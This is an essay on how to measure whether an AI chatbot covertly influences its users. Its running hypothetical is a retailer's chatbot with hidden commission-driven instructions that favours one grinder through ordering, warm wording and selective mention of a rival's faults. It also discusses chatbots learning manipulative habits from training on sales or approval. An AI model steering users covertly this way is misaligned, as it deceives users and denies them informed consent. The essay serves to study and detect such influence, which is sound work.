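# Measuring whether an AI system's influence on its users is covert

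## What makes influence covert, and why it is worth measuring

An AI system's influence on its users is covert to the extent that they are unaware of how the system changes what they believe, prefer, feel or do. This matters because many people now take advice from chatbots on subjects such as purchases, politics and health, and they usually see only the advice. Measuring covert influence means finding out whether the system changed the user and what the user knew about it. Most of the methods come from psychology, where experimenters have long needed to know what participants had guessed about the experiment.

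Suppose a shopper asks the chatbot on a retailer's website for a good coffee grinder at a reasonable price. The retailer has given the chatbot hidden instructions to favour one manufacturer's grinders, because that manufacturer pays a commission on each sale. The chatbot lists the manufacturer's grinder first and describes it warmly. Its only comment on a cheaper rival is that some buyers find it noisy. Everything the chatbot says is true, and the shopper buys the favoured grinder and thinks the advice was good.

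*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. Covertness is one of four axes along which the paper compares notions of manipulation, and the others are incentive, intent and harm. An incentive exists when influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training. Intent, which in the paper's usage implies nothing about a mind, is present when one can understand the system's behaviour as the result of planning towards some objective. Harm concerns whether the influence leaves the person worse off, and people will disagree about what counts as worse.

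Covert influence does not require an explicit instruction like the one in the grinder case. Carroll and colleagues focus mostly on systems that influence people in ways no designer intended. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing that contains them. It can also acquire them when its training rewards clicks, purchases or approval, since pressure and flattery may earn more of these than plain advice. A retailer's chatbot trained only to complete more sales might learn to steer shoppers towards whatever they find hardest to refuse. That chatbot and the one in the grinder case would both have a hidden objective, meaning an aim, given or learned, that nobody has told the user about.

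Carroll and colleagues argue that covert influence matters because a person cannot consent to influence she does not know about, and may fail to resist influence she does not want. If the shopper had known about the commission, she would have had a reason to read reviews elsewhere, ask the chatbot what was good about the rival, or discount the chatbot's praise as she would a salesman's. She might also have decided that she did not mind.

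### Five things that can be hidden

"Unaware of how" can mean several things. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how it was trained, or even that a system is operating at all, and they doubt that any one answer about which of these matters will hold in every context. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, similarly asks those who define manipulation as hidden influence whether the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence must be hidden. On the last reading, any AI-written message not labeled as such would be manipulative, which seems far too broad.

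The word "covert" is too vague for an evaluation, so it helps to separate five facts that an evaluator could ask a user about.

| What may be hidden | The fact in the grinder case | What the shopper may believe |
|---|---|---|
| That influence is occurring | The chatbot is steering her choice | It is reporting search results |
| The aim | To sell one manufacturer's grinder | To find the grinder that suits her |
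| The method | The order, the warm wording, a rival's fault without its merits | An even-handed comparison |
| Who benefits | The manufacturer, and the retailer through its commission | The shop earns the same whichever she buys |
| The effect on her | She would otherwise have bought the cheaper grinder | She would have chosen this one anyway |

A shopper can know any one of these and miss the others. Someone who distrusts all shops knows roughly who benefits, but may still take this answer as neutral because it sounds neutral. A shopper who sees a small "sponsored" label learns that influence is occurring and gets a hint of who pays for it. She learns nothing about the rival's merits that the answer left out, and she may feel that reading the label has made her cautious enough. A journalist with a leaked copy of the retailer's instructions would know the aim exactly, but could not predict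 from it which words the chatbot will use.

The aim and the beneficiary are easy to confuse. If a retailer favoured the same grinder because customers seldom return it, the chatbot's aim would be unchanged but the shopper would also benefit, and she may well care about that difference.

The effect is the hardest of the five for her to know. She would have to compare her choice with the one she would have made without the chatbot's influence, and reading about the chatbot can't give her that comparison. Experiments can provide it for groups of shoppers, but seldom for an individual. So if users are asked only whether they noticed that the chatbot was promoting something, they can score high and still know nothing about how it affected their choices.

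### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Much of the interest in covertness comes from an argument about manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that "manipulation is hidden influence". In their view, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. They call an influence hidden when the person is not conscious of it and could not easily have become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision.

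The second condition matters when a user could easily have noticed the influence but didn't. Suppose there is a "sponsored" label in grey type, but the shopper scrolls past it. She is unaware of the influence, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition it is covert to some degree. But she could have found out with a glance, so by Susser and colleagues' definition it is probably not hidden. An evaluator who wants to apply both definitions needs to record what users discovered and what they could readily have discovered.

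This account also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in the narrow sense that Susser and colleagues use, offers reasons that a person can assess, as when the chatbot points out that one grinder has a five-year guarantee and the other has one year. Coercion removes options until only one is reasonable. People usually notice when either is used on them. Deception plants a false belief, as when the chatbot falsely claims that the rival grinder is out of stock. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation, and so do Carroll and colleagues, but other kinds need no falsehood. For example, the chatbot could show a $400 grinder first so that $150 looks modest, or play on the shopper's worry about serving guests bad coffee.

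Nudges, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, are deliberate changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without removing any option. They may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it informs people and encourages them to slow down. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level, because this exploits a bias and works outside awareness, but they add that the benefit may justify it.

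Hidden influence, on their view, damages a person's authorship of her own decisions. If she knows that someone is trying to steer her, she can take that into account when she decides. Otherwise, she acts for reasons she cannot recognise, and feels "played" when she later finds out.

However, a lot of ordinary manipulation is not hidden. Klenk gives two examples. In the first, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing, and the buyers are fully aware that the agent is manipulating them. The second is the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start but so tiresome to cancel that people give up trying, and they can see exactly what the company is doing to them.

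Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2021) had already included several other examples of manipulation that the target can notice. In one, also from Barnhill, a father spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a woman who works in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) adds nagging and peer pressure, which are both fairly easy to notice. There is also testimony from users. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by Klenk, cites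 a 2021 study of deceptive web design whose title begins "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it".

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that buyers at the house viewing notice the smell, and perhaps the trick, but not its effect on their opinion of the house. In the table's terms, the method is open and the effect is hidden. People who sell by scent do seem to rely on something like this. *Smellbound* (Cohen, 2012), a magazine article on scent marketing, reports that estate agents recommend baking before a showing and that retailers have turned to subtler scents to influence shoppers without their being conscious of it. The reply is plausible for many real buyers, but it does not answer Klenk's case, in which the buyers know everything and the smell still works. It would take an experiment to find out how often such buyers exist.

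The subscription case needs a different answer. One option is to classify it as coercion. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. Calling the trapped subscriber coerced seems strained, because they also describe coercion as reducing a person's acceptable options to one, and she can still cancel with enough effort. A better answer may be that when she signed up, the company hid how hard it would be to leave. On this view, the sign-up was covert and the cancellation page is plain obstruction.

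Susser and colleagues have a third answer, for open guilt-tripping and temptation. They suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, and they call attempted covertness central to manipulation. This may be true of some guilt trips, but it does not fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes no attempt to hide the aim.

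Klenk's 2021 paper also makes an objection that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, then an influence that the target uncovers was never manipulation. If two shoppers receive the same answer about grinders and only one notices the slant, the retailer has manipulated only the other, though it did exactly the same thing to both. Klenk thinks this is backwards, because what makes an act manipulative should be something about the manipulator. He also objects on moral and political grounds that the definition suggests victims should have been sharper, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating companies.

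He allows that defenders could argue instead that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but says that Susser and colleagues reject this option. Their text looks less clear-cut. They make the attempt central and reserve the word "succeeded" for cases where the target stays unaware. On this reading, the retailer's instructions and design choices determine whether it tried to manipulate the shopper. Researchers need to question users only to find out whether the attempt worked, which depends on whether the shopper stayed unaware.

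Klenk's own proposal does not require covertness. On his account, a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it is effective and is indifferent to whether it shows the target any reasons. The grinder chatbot could then be manipulative even under a large banner announcing the commission, if the retailer chose the chatbot's wording simply because it sells. How to define manipulation remains an open question. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) concludes that there is no single definition, and suggests influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, with hidden influence as a common form. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned two special issues of debate on the topic after Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen published book-length accounts within months of each other.

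The counterexamples seem strong enough that nobody should build a measure on the premise that manipulation is always covert. A covertness measure doesn't need that premise, because it can show what share of users, at a particular time, did not know a particular fact about how a system was influencing them. Those users could not have consented to that influence and had little chance of resisting it, however manipulation is defined. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that reducing covertness should reduce the risk of unwanted manipulation, whether or not covertness is part of the definition.

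The same measure would make a poor manipulation score, because a roach motel would do very well on it. A chatbot could also improve its score over the years without changing, if its users grew more suspicious. This is a version of Klenk's worry about shifting the burden to victims. Even a high covertness score doesn't establish that users have lost autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that someone can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

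### Noticing an influence and objecting to it

Whether influence is covert depends on what the shopper knew. Evaluators also need to find out what she would do or say if she knew about it, because people fail to notice a great deal of harmless influence.

Some of this influence is unavoidable. The chatbot has to list the grinders in some order, and whichever comes first will probably sell a little better. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Klenk observes that many everyday decisions come from unconscious mental processes, and that these often seem perfectly legitimate. He also mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may pay no attention to what the nurse is doing, but nobody would call it manipulation.

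The shopping assistant will do many things like this. It might sort by price, leave out models that the shop cannot deliver, and keep its descriptions short. Each of these may change which grinder a shopper buys, and few shoppers could name any of them afterwards. An evaluator who asked only what shoppers had noticed might therefore rate the delivery filter as covert as the commission.

The shopper would probably react differently to the two omissions if she found out about them. She would most likely not mind, or even be grateful, that the chatbot had left out grinders the shop could not deliver, but if she learned about the commission, she might go back and look at the rival. That possibility gives the retailer a reason to keep quiet about the commission, and it is a fair sign that the hiding matters.

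Some influence is inevitable, but that does not excuse every way of exerting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the grinders must appear in some order, but that does not justify an order that the retailer has sold.

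The shopper's answer on finding out may also depend on what she is asked. She could be pleased with the grinder but annoyed at how she came to buy it. She could also accept that a shop wants to sell some products more than others, and object only that the chatbot didn't mention the rival's merits. She can approve of the purchase without approving of the retailer's aim or the chatbot's method, and a single question about whether she was "happy with the recommendation" would probably measure only her approval of the purchase.

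Knowing about an influence does not guarantee that a person can resist it, either. The marketing expert in Klenk's example knew what the advertisements were doing, tried to ignore them, and still found her mind changing. The subscriber who cannot face the cancellation page noticed everything and objects to it, so a study of what users failed to notice would miss her complaint.

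## Turning the question into quantities an experiment can estimate

An evaluator of the grinder chatbot wants to know whether it changed what the shopper bought, whether it would still have done so if she had known about the commission, and what she thinks of it once she does know. The evaluator can answer the first two questions for shoppers on average by comparing groups of similar shoppers, and the third by asking the shoppers afterwards.

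### Four groups of shoppers

The evaluator randomly assigns each shopper to one of two chatbots, identical except that only one has the retailer's hidden instructions. Before the chat, a random half of each group sees a notice that the retailer pushes one manufacturer's grinder for a commission. The notice is a disclosure, meaning any attempt to tell users about an influence. The invented figures below are the share of each of the four resulting groups that buys the promoted grinder.

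| | Nobody told | Everybody told |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with hidden instructions | 50% | 35% |
| Chatbot without them | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of the instructions | 30 points | 15 points |

The 30 points are the untold effect: purchases with the influence minus purchases without it, when nobody knows. The 15 points are the told effect, which is the same difference when the evaluator has told everybody. The share of the effect that depends on users not knowing is then:

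(untold effect − told effect) ÷ untold effect = (30 − 15) ÷ 30 = 50%

Of every 100 untold shoppers who used the slanted chatbot, 20 would have bought the grinder anyway, 15 bought it because of the chatbot and would have done so even after seeing the notice, and 15 bought it only because they had not seen the notice. These figures assume that the slant never puts anyone off the grinder and that the notice never attracts anyone to it. Nobody can tell which shoppers are which. But because shoppers were assigned to the told and untold groups at random, the told shoppers show roughly what the untold ones would have done if they had seen the notice. This estimates the transparency counterfactual, which is what users would have believed or done under the same influence had they known about it.

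The experiment needs a group that sees the notice but uses the neutral chatbot, because a notice that names a brand can change sales of that brand by itself. Suppose only 10% of this group had bought the grinder, because the word "commission" put people off. The told effect would then be 35 minus 10, or 25 points, and only a sixth of the chatbot's influence would depend on concealment. An evaluator who compared only the two groups with the slanted chatbot would have seen the same fall from 50% to 35% in both cases, and would have attributed all of it to the loss of secrecy.

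The share can also fall outside 0 to 100%. It is negative if shoppers trust a chatbot more for being open about its commission and buy more of the promoted grinders. It exceeds 100% if the told shoppers turn against the grinder, which may be a sign of reactance, the tendency to reject something because one feels pushed towards it. The share means little when the untold effect is close to zero, so a report should always give both effects alongside it. The share is also hard to estimate precisely. With 400 shoppers in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 50% in the example would run from about 27% to 73%.

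Medical researchers use the same arrangement to separate a drug's own effect from the effect of expecting it. In the balanced placebo design, half the participants receive a drug and half a placebo, and the experimenter tells half of each group the truth and the other half the opposite. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* notes that researchers traditionally used it for everyday drugs such as caffeine, nicotine and alcohol. People who take the drug believing it is a placebo show the drug's own effect, and people who take the placebo believing it is the drug show the effect of expectation. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that if a drug works differently on people who know they are taking it, an ordinary trial without all four groups will over- or underestimate the drug's effect when it subtracts the placebo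 group's result from the drug group's. The evaluator in the grinder study wants to measure that kind of interaction.

However, two treatments can interact without one of them working through the other, as Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*. The 50% in the example therefore means only that this notice, with this wording and timing, removed half of the chatbot's effect. A vaguer notice might have removed less.

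The balanced placebo design also raises an ethical problem, because it requires deceiving participants in two of its four groups, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out. The chatbot version needs an outright falsehood in only one group, the shoppers who see the notice and then use the neutral chatbot, because the evaluator can say nothing to the untold shoppers. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used this four-condition design with 24 participants, who wore virtual-reality headsets and argued with a chatbot that received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. In one condition, the participants believed that the chatbot was reading these signals when it was not. The grinder study could avoid the falsehood by telling shoppers that some versions of the chatbot have instructions to favour a particular grinder and that they may have been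 given one of these. This weaker disclosure would probably give a larger told effect than a plain statement would.

### Correcting for people who miss the notice

People who are told about an influence may still not notice it. Noticing here means that a user correctly recognizes, at the time, that a particular influence is present. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), nearly two in three shoppers could not identify the promoted products even after a warning and labels. One of Wei and colleagues' participants knew about the sensing but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), by contrast, participants detected that an AI system was tailoring its arguments to their personal information, although nobody had told them.

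Suppose that 10% of the untold shoppers notice the chatbot's slant and that the notice raises this to 60%. The notice has then changed what half of the shoppers know. If it affects purchases only by making people notice, the whole 15-point fall must come from that half:

fall among those who came to notice = 15 points ÷ (60% − 10%) = 30 points

This is an average over shoppers who spot the slant when shown the notice but would otherwise have missed it. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this kind of average a local average treatment effect, because it covers only the people whose treatment status the random assignment changes. Simply comparing shoppers who spotted the slant with those who didn't could mislead, because those who spot it are probably warier to begin with and would have bought fewer promoted grinders anyway. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment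 Effect*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, warns against the equivalent comparison because people who do not take up a treatment are unlikely to be a random subset of those who were offered it.

The correction can change the conclusion a good deal. If noticing the slant would lower purchases by the same 30 points for everyone, then 53% of shoppers would buy the grinder if none noticed and 23% if all did. The chatbot's effect would be 33 points in the first case and 3 in the second, so about nine-tenths of it would depend on people not noticing, compared with half before the correction. The nine-tenths is an extrapolation, though, because the 40% who missed the notice may be people who would not have cared about a commission, and this experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted.

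This approach assumes that telling users about the slant affects their choices only by making them notice it, which statisticians call an exclusion restriction. This assumption can easily fail. In *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, Vilfort and Zhang (2023) mention that in economic experiments that use random information to change beliefs, the information may also affect what people do through their emotions. A shopper might find the notice irritating and leave without buying the grinder, whether or not she spots the slant. She might also resist because she guesses that the researchers want her to, which is called a demand effect.

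If irritation alone lowers purchases by 5 points, whatever the chatbot does, then only 10 of the 15 points came through noticing, and the true fall among those who came to notice is 20 points instead of 30. A weaker notice makes this error much larger. If the notice had raised noticing by only 10 percentage points, the same irritation would inflate the estimate by 50 points.

Told shoppers with the neutral chatbot have no slant to notice, so if they buy fewer grinders than untold shoppers with the same chatbot, the notice must be reducing purchases in some other way. In the irritation example, they would buy at 15% instead of 20%, and the told effect would be 20 points. Dividing the difference between the untold and told effects (10 points) by the 50-point rise in noticing then gives the right answer of 20. Dividing that difference is therefore safer than dividing the raw fall in purchases.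 This still fails if the notice irritates people more when the chatbot is slanted, and no comparison of the four groups would reveal that.

The notice may also affect shoppers who would have noticed the influence without it. For example, a shopper who already suspected the chatbot may act on her suspicion only when the notice confirms it. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) gives a formula that includes such shoppers. It divides the 15 points by the 60% of shoppers who notice after being told, which gives 25 points. This is the average effect of the notice on that 60%, including those who would have noticed anyway. The formula requires that the notice has no average effect on shoppers who never notice. Both formulas also require that the notice does not stop anyone from noticing, as it might if a small "sponsored" label persuaded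 shoppers that the rest of the answer was neutral.

The noticing rates will contain errors. These rates usually come from awareness probes, which are questions asked after the interaction to find out whether someone noticed or suspected anything. If 80% of the shoppers who noticed answer the probe correctly, and 20% of those who did not notice guess right, the measured rates would be 26% and 56% instead of 10% and 60%. Dividing 15 points by this 30-point gap gives 50 points instead of the correct 30.

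Nakamura and Imai show that three separate probes are enough to recover the true rate, provided that each is better than chance and that their errors are unrelated among people who are alike in whether they really noticed and in their known characteristics. They apply this to an experiment that taught people to recognise false news. About 82% of participants got each comprehension question right, but only 66% got all three, and Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had really taken in the lesson. They also warn that dropping everyone who fails a check can introduce substantial bias.

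### Why a surviving effect is not an endorsed one

In the example, the chatbot still sells an extra 15 grinders per 100 shoppers after everyone has seen the notice. The retailer might argue that these customers know about the commission and are happy with it. Some may be, since a shopper might decide that a shop has to earn money somehow and that the grinder is still a good one.

Others may not have taken in the notice. Four in ten of the shoppers who were told still did not notice the slant. If the chatbot's effect is 33 points on people who do not notice and 3 points on people who do, as in the extrapolation above, then about 13 of the 15 remaining points come from shoppers who missed the slant, whose purchases are not evidence of informed approval.

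Still others may object to what the chatbot is doing and try to discount its praise, but buy the grinder anyway, much as the marketing expert failed to ignore the baby advertisements. They show resistance, which is an informed user's attempt to avoid or undo an influence, whether or not it succeeds. Studies of AI systems suggest that such people exist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that telling people a political chatbot's aim and instructions left about half of its effect intact, although these people also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* recognised the tailoring and were still influenced by it. People can also be wrong about what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI-written summaries often swayed participants who had marked them as unhelpful.

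If the effect disappears once people know about it, we also can't conclude that they found the influence objectionable, because they may only have disliked being pushed. For example, if the retailer had told the chatbot to favour a grinder because its rivals had faulty wiring, shoppers who saw a notice about "instructions to favour one grinder" might avoid that grinder out of reactance, then approve of the instructions when they heard the reason.

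So an evaluator has to measure endorsement separately, by asking informed users whether they approve, and has to say what they are approving of. Endorsement can have three objects:

- The process. Is it acceptable for the chatbot to praise one grinder and mention only the faults of its rival?
- The aim. Is it acceptable for the shop to try to sell the grinder that earns it a commission?
- The resulting choice. Now that you know this, do you still want the grinder?

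The answers can differ. A retailer deciding whether to offer refunds needs to know whether users approve of the choice, while a regulator writing rules about sales chatbots has more use for their opinions of the process. Skilful influence can also produce approval of the choice more easily than the other two, because the warm description that persuaded someone to buy the grinder may keep making it seem like a good purchase.

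Research on AI persuasion has started to measure approval of the process itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters. They varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade and whether a person or a chatbot made the contact. People found outreach less acceptable when it aimed to persuade, and also when a chatbot carried it out. The participants had not experienced the outreach themselves, so their answers show what people think of the practice, but not whether someone persuaded by a chatbot would want their old opinion back.

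Combining the two effects with users' judgements gives the following possible verdicts. Users' judgements count only if they have understood the disclosure.

| Effect of the influence | What informed users think | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No untold effect | Any answer | No sign of influence on this outcome; others may still have changed |
| Survives, but few told users noticed | Too few informed users to say | Undecided; the evaluator needs a clearer disclosure |
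| Survives among users who noticed | Approve of process, aim and choice | Endorsed influence, which did not need concealment |
| Survives among users who noticed | Approve of the choice, object to the process or aim | Welcome result, unwelcome influence |
| Survives among users who noticed | Object to the choice as well | Unwanted influence that users cannot easily resist |
| Shrinks or disappears | Object to the process or aim | Unwanted influence that depended on concealment |
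| Shrinks or disappears | Approve of the process and aim | Concealment mattered; reactance or second thoughts about the product may explain why |
| Grows | Any answer | Influence did not depend on concealment; the disclosure may have increased trust |

Many real results will fall between these rows, with some users approving and others objecting, and an average can hide a minority who object strongly. Evaluators can also wrongly conclude that an effect has "survived intact" or "disappeared" when the study was too small to detect the change. They should decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, set this margin at 3.7 points on a 100-point scale before testing whether a label identifying the chatbot as an AI had any effect.

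### The order of measures in a session

Most of these measures give something away. Asking a shopper whether the chatbot seemed to favour any product tells her that it might have, and she cannot then go back to being unaware. The measures that need an unaware shopper therefore have to come first:

1. Ask what she wants from a grinder and how much she would like to spend, without mentioning promotion.
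2. Show her the notice if she is in a told group, and let her use the chatbot.
3. Record what she buys.
4. Ask how satisfied she is and, in her own words, why she chose that grinder.
5. Put the awareness probes, beginning with an open question such as whether anything about the chat struck her, and only then asking about particular products or methods.
6. Tell her exactly what the chatbot did, and check that she has understood.
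7. Let her change her purchase, and then ask what she thinks of the process and the aim.
8. Finish the debriefing, which means telling her what the experiment hid and why, including any false notice.

The experiment has to record the shopper's purchase and her satisfaction before the awareness probes, because a suspicious shopper may buy something else, and she may feel less pleased with the grinder once someone hints at a trick. The probes begin with an open question because a specific one can suggest the answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour could incline them to say yes.

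In step 7 the evaluator offers the new choice before asking for opinions, because a shopper who has just called the chatbot's methods unacceptable may feel she ought to return the grinder to be consistent. The drawback is that her decision may then influence her opinions. If the evaluator cares more about opinions than choices, it would be reasonable to reverse the order, or to randomize it and check whether it makes a difference.

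Probing shoppers after the purchase also has drawbacks. The probes are meant to measure whether a shopper noticed the influence at the time, but one who works out the trick only when she reads the probe will look as if she had known all along. Late measures also make it harder to establish what caused what. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing and anger after they had measured attitudes, and acknowledge that they cannot formally show that these reactions reduced the chatbot's effect. One remedy is to probe a small random group of shoppers before they buy and exclude them when calculating the untold and told effects.

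Using the same people for both the untold and the told conditions saves money, but it mixes the effect of disclosure with the effect of order. In Wei and colleagues' headset study, all participants had two conversations before learning about the sensing and two afterwards, because once told, they could not become unaware again. The sensing made less difference to how persuasive people found the chatbot in the later conversations, but by then the participants had also had more practice and were on their third and fourth topics. Wei and colleagues recommend telling only some participants, chosen at random, to separate the two effects.

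For the same reason, the change of purchase in step 7 cannot substitute for the told effect. A shopper who reads about the commission before the chat can discount the chatbot's praise as she hears it. The shopper in step 7 has already heard the praise, chosen the grinder and explained why she likes it, and she may keep it because changing her mind takes effort.

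## Measuring whether users noticed the influence

A shopper who notices that the chatbot is pushing one grinder may say so during the chat, for example by asking "are you getting paid for this?" More often she will say nothing, so the evaluator has to ask her afterwards, when her memory has begun to fade.

### Ways of asking

The most direct method is to put a small flag beside every message and ask users to click it when something seems wrong. This records when users notice something and in which message. It misses users who notice something but are too busy to click or don't think it is worth reporting. Users can also guess from the flags that the evaluator expects trouble. Searching the chat logs for messages in which users challenge the AI unprompted avoids giving them this hint, but it finds only the users who speak up.

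After the chat, the evaluator can ask an open question, such as "Did anything about the chat strike you?" A shopper who replies that the chatbot kept returning to one brand has very probably noticed the slant. But another shopper who noticed it may say only that the chatbot was friendly. Someone also has to decide whether vague answers like "it seemed to know what it liked" count as noticing.

Funnel questioning starts with an open question and narrows step by step. For the grinder chatbot, it might go like this:

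1. What did you think of the chat?
2. Did anything about the chatbot's answers seem odd?
3. Did it treat some grinders differently from others?
4. Did it seem to want you to buy a particular one, and if so, which?
5. Why might it have wanted that?

The evaluator shows one question at a time, doesn't let the shopper go back, and records where she first mentions the slant. If she first mentions it at question 1 or 2, she probably noticed it during the chat. If she first mentions it at question 4, she may have worked it out while reading question 3. The noticing rate therefore depends on which question the evaluator uses as the cut-off, so they should choose it before seeing any answers.

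An identification question asks the shopper to pick the promoted grinder from a list. This tests her knowledge instead of relying on her own report. With four grinders on the list, guessing would be right 25% of the time. But she may pick the right one only because the chatbot named it first or because she bought it. The question also misses anyone who sensed a sales pitch but has forgotten the brand.

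Rating scales are the least direct measure. The shopper might rate, from 1 to 7, how far she agrees that the chatbot was trying to influence her. These scales are cheap to run and easy to compare across studies, but she could answer 5 because she noticed the slant or because she thinks all shops try to influence customers. Rating scales are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

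An evaluator can check for acquiescence by giving a random half of the shoppers the opposite statement. Suppose 40% of one half agree that the chatbot favoured one grinder, and 70% of the other half agree that it treated all the grinders evenly. The two figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of shoppers would probably have agreed with both statements.

### Reports of influence that was not there

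Some people report influence that they never encountered. In two memory experiments, 17% of participants said they had been aware of using words from an earlier list to answer a test, although none of those words could be an answer. Such reports are false alarms, and chatbots may well produce more of them, because any chatbot that discusses grinders has to name some brands, and a wary shopper may take that for advertising.

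The evaluator therefore has to put the same questions to shoppers who used the neutral chatbot. The hit rate is the share of people exposed to the influence who report it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unexposed people who report it. Suppose the evaluator tries two questions, each on 200 shoppers with the slanted chatbot and 200 with the neutral one, and gets these invented results:

| Question | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
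|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot favour any grinder? | 60% | 45% | 0.25 − (−0.13) = 0.38 |
| Did anything about the chat strike you? | 20% | 4% | −0.84 − (−1.75) = 0.91 |

The last column is the sensitivity index d-prime:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula is based on a model in which every shopper leaves the chat with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, and the slant moves the whole curve up by d-prime standard deviations. A shopper reports a slant if her suspicion passes some threshold. A leading question lowers the threshold in both groups, so hits and false alarms both rise even though no one has noticed more.

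A d-prime of 0 means the answers don't distinguish the two groups. At a d-prime of 1, someone who favors neither answer would be right about 69% of the time. In the example, the direct question produces three times as many hits as the open one but separates the groups less well. An evaluator who looked only at hit rates would pick the worse question and conclude that most shoppers noticed.

With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval around a d-prime of 0.91 runs from about 0.54 to 1.28, so small studies cannot rank questions with much confidence. D-prime also describes the group rather than each shopper. A value of 0.9 could come from a few people who saw the slant clearly and many who saw nothing. Reports should give the hit and false-alarm rates alongside it. The neutral chatbot also has to be neutral in practice, because if it describes one grinder more warmly, some of the "false"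 alarms are correct.

### Whether people admit what they noticed

A low hit rate can also mean that people noticed the influence but didn't say so. Two of the four studies in *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012) tested this by telling participants about the deception and then seeing who admitted knowing about it.

In an initial survey of 77 psychologists who deceive participants in experiments, all but two questioned participants about their suspicions, most often in an interview with the experimenter, and 55% used funnel questioning. Well over half discarded the data of anyone who was fully aware of the deception, so which data they kept depended on participants answering honestly.

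In the second study, an accomplice posing as a former participant met 624 students on their way into the laboratory and told half of them that the experimenters would give them a fake test score to manipulate their mood. Raters later scored the students' answers for awareness on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The average was only 1.78. Students who had been told about the fake score scored 0.24 standard deviations above the others, which is a very small difference of the same kind that d-prime measures. Answering on a computer instead of to an experimenter raised awareness scores by 0.28 standard deviations, and offering a $5 gift certificate for naming the study's purpose raised them by 0.27.

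For the third study, with 139 students, Blackhart and colleagues moved the accomplice inside the laboratory, where students were less distracted. They also put all the questions on a computer, required students to spend at least five minutes on them, and appealed more strongly to scientific integrity. This worked better, but only 36 of the 69 students who knew the secret scored 4 or 5. Because all these changes were made at once, nobody can tell which one helped. Offering extra course credit for naming the study's purpose made students more willing to voice suspicions but less willing to admit that someone had tipped them off, perhaps because they feared losing the credit.

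The fourth study asked 456 students what would affect their decision to speak up. The most common worry was ruining the study (44%), followed by losing credit or payment (39%), getting someone else into trouble (35%), getting into trouble themselves (31%) and looking foolish (26%). They expected to be least forthcoming if nobody asked and most forthcoming on a computer.

Chatbot users may be more candid than these students because they have no fellow student to protect. But paid online participants have the same reason to worry about losing their payment. Before the probes, an evaluator can tell them that their payment is safe and that reporting something odd will help the study. The evaluator can also repeat Blackhart and colleagues' check by telling some shoppers about the commission, confirming that they understood, and counting how many mention it when questioned later.

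Asking after the debriefing would be a poor solution to the problem. In the second study, awareness scores rose from 1.78 to 2.32 after the experimenters revealed the deception, both among students who had known nothing and among those who had known something. Some of these students may have claimed to have known all along to avoid looking gullible.

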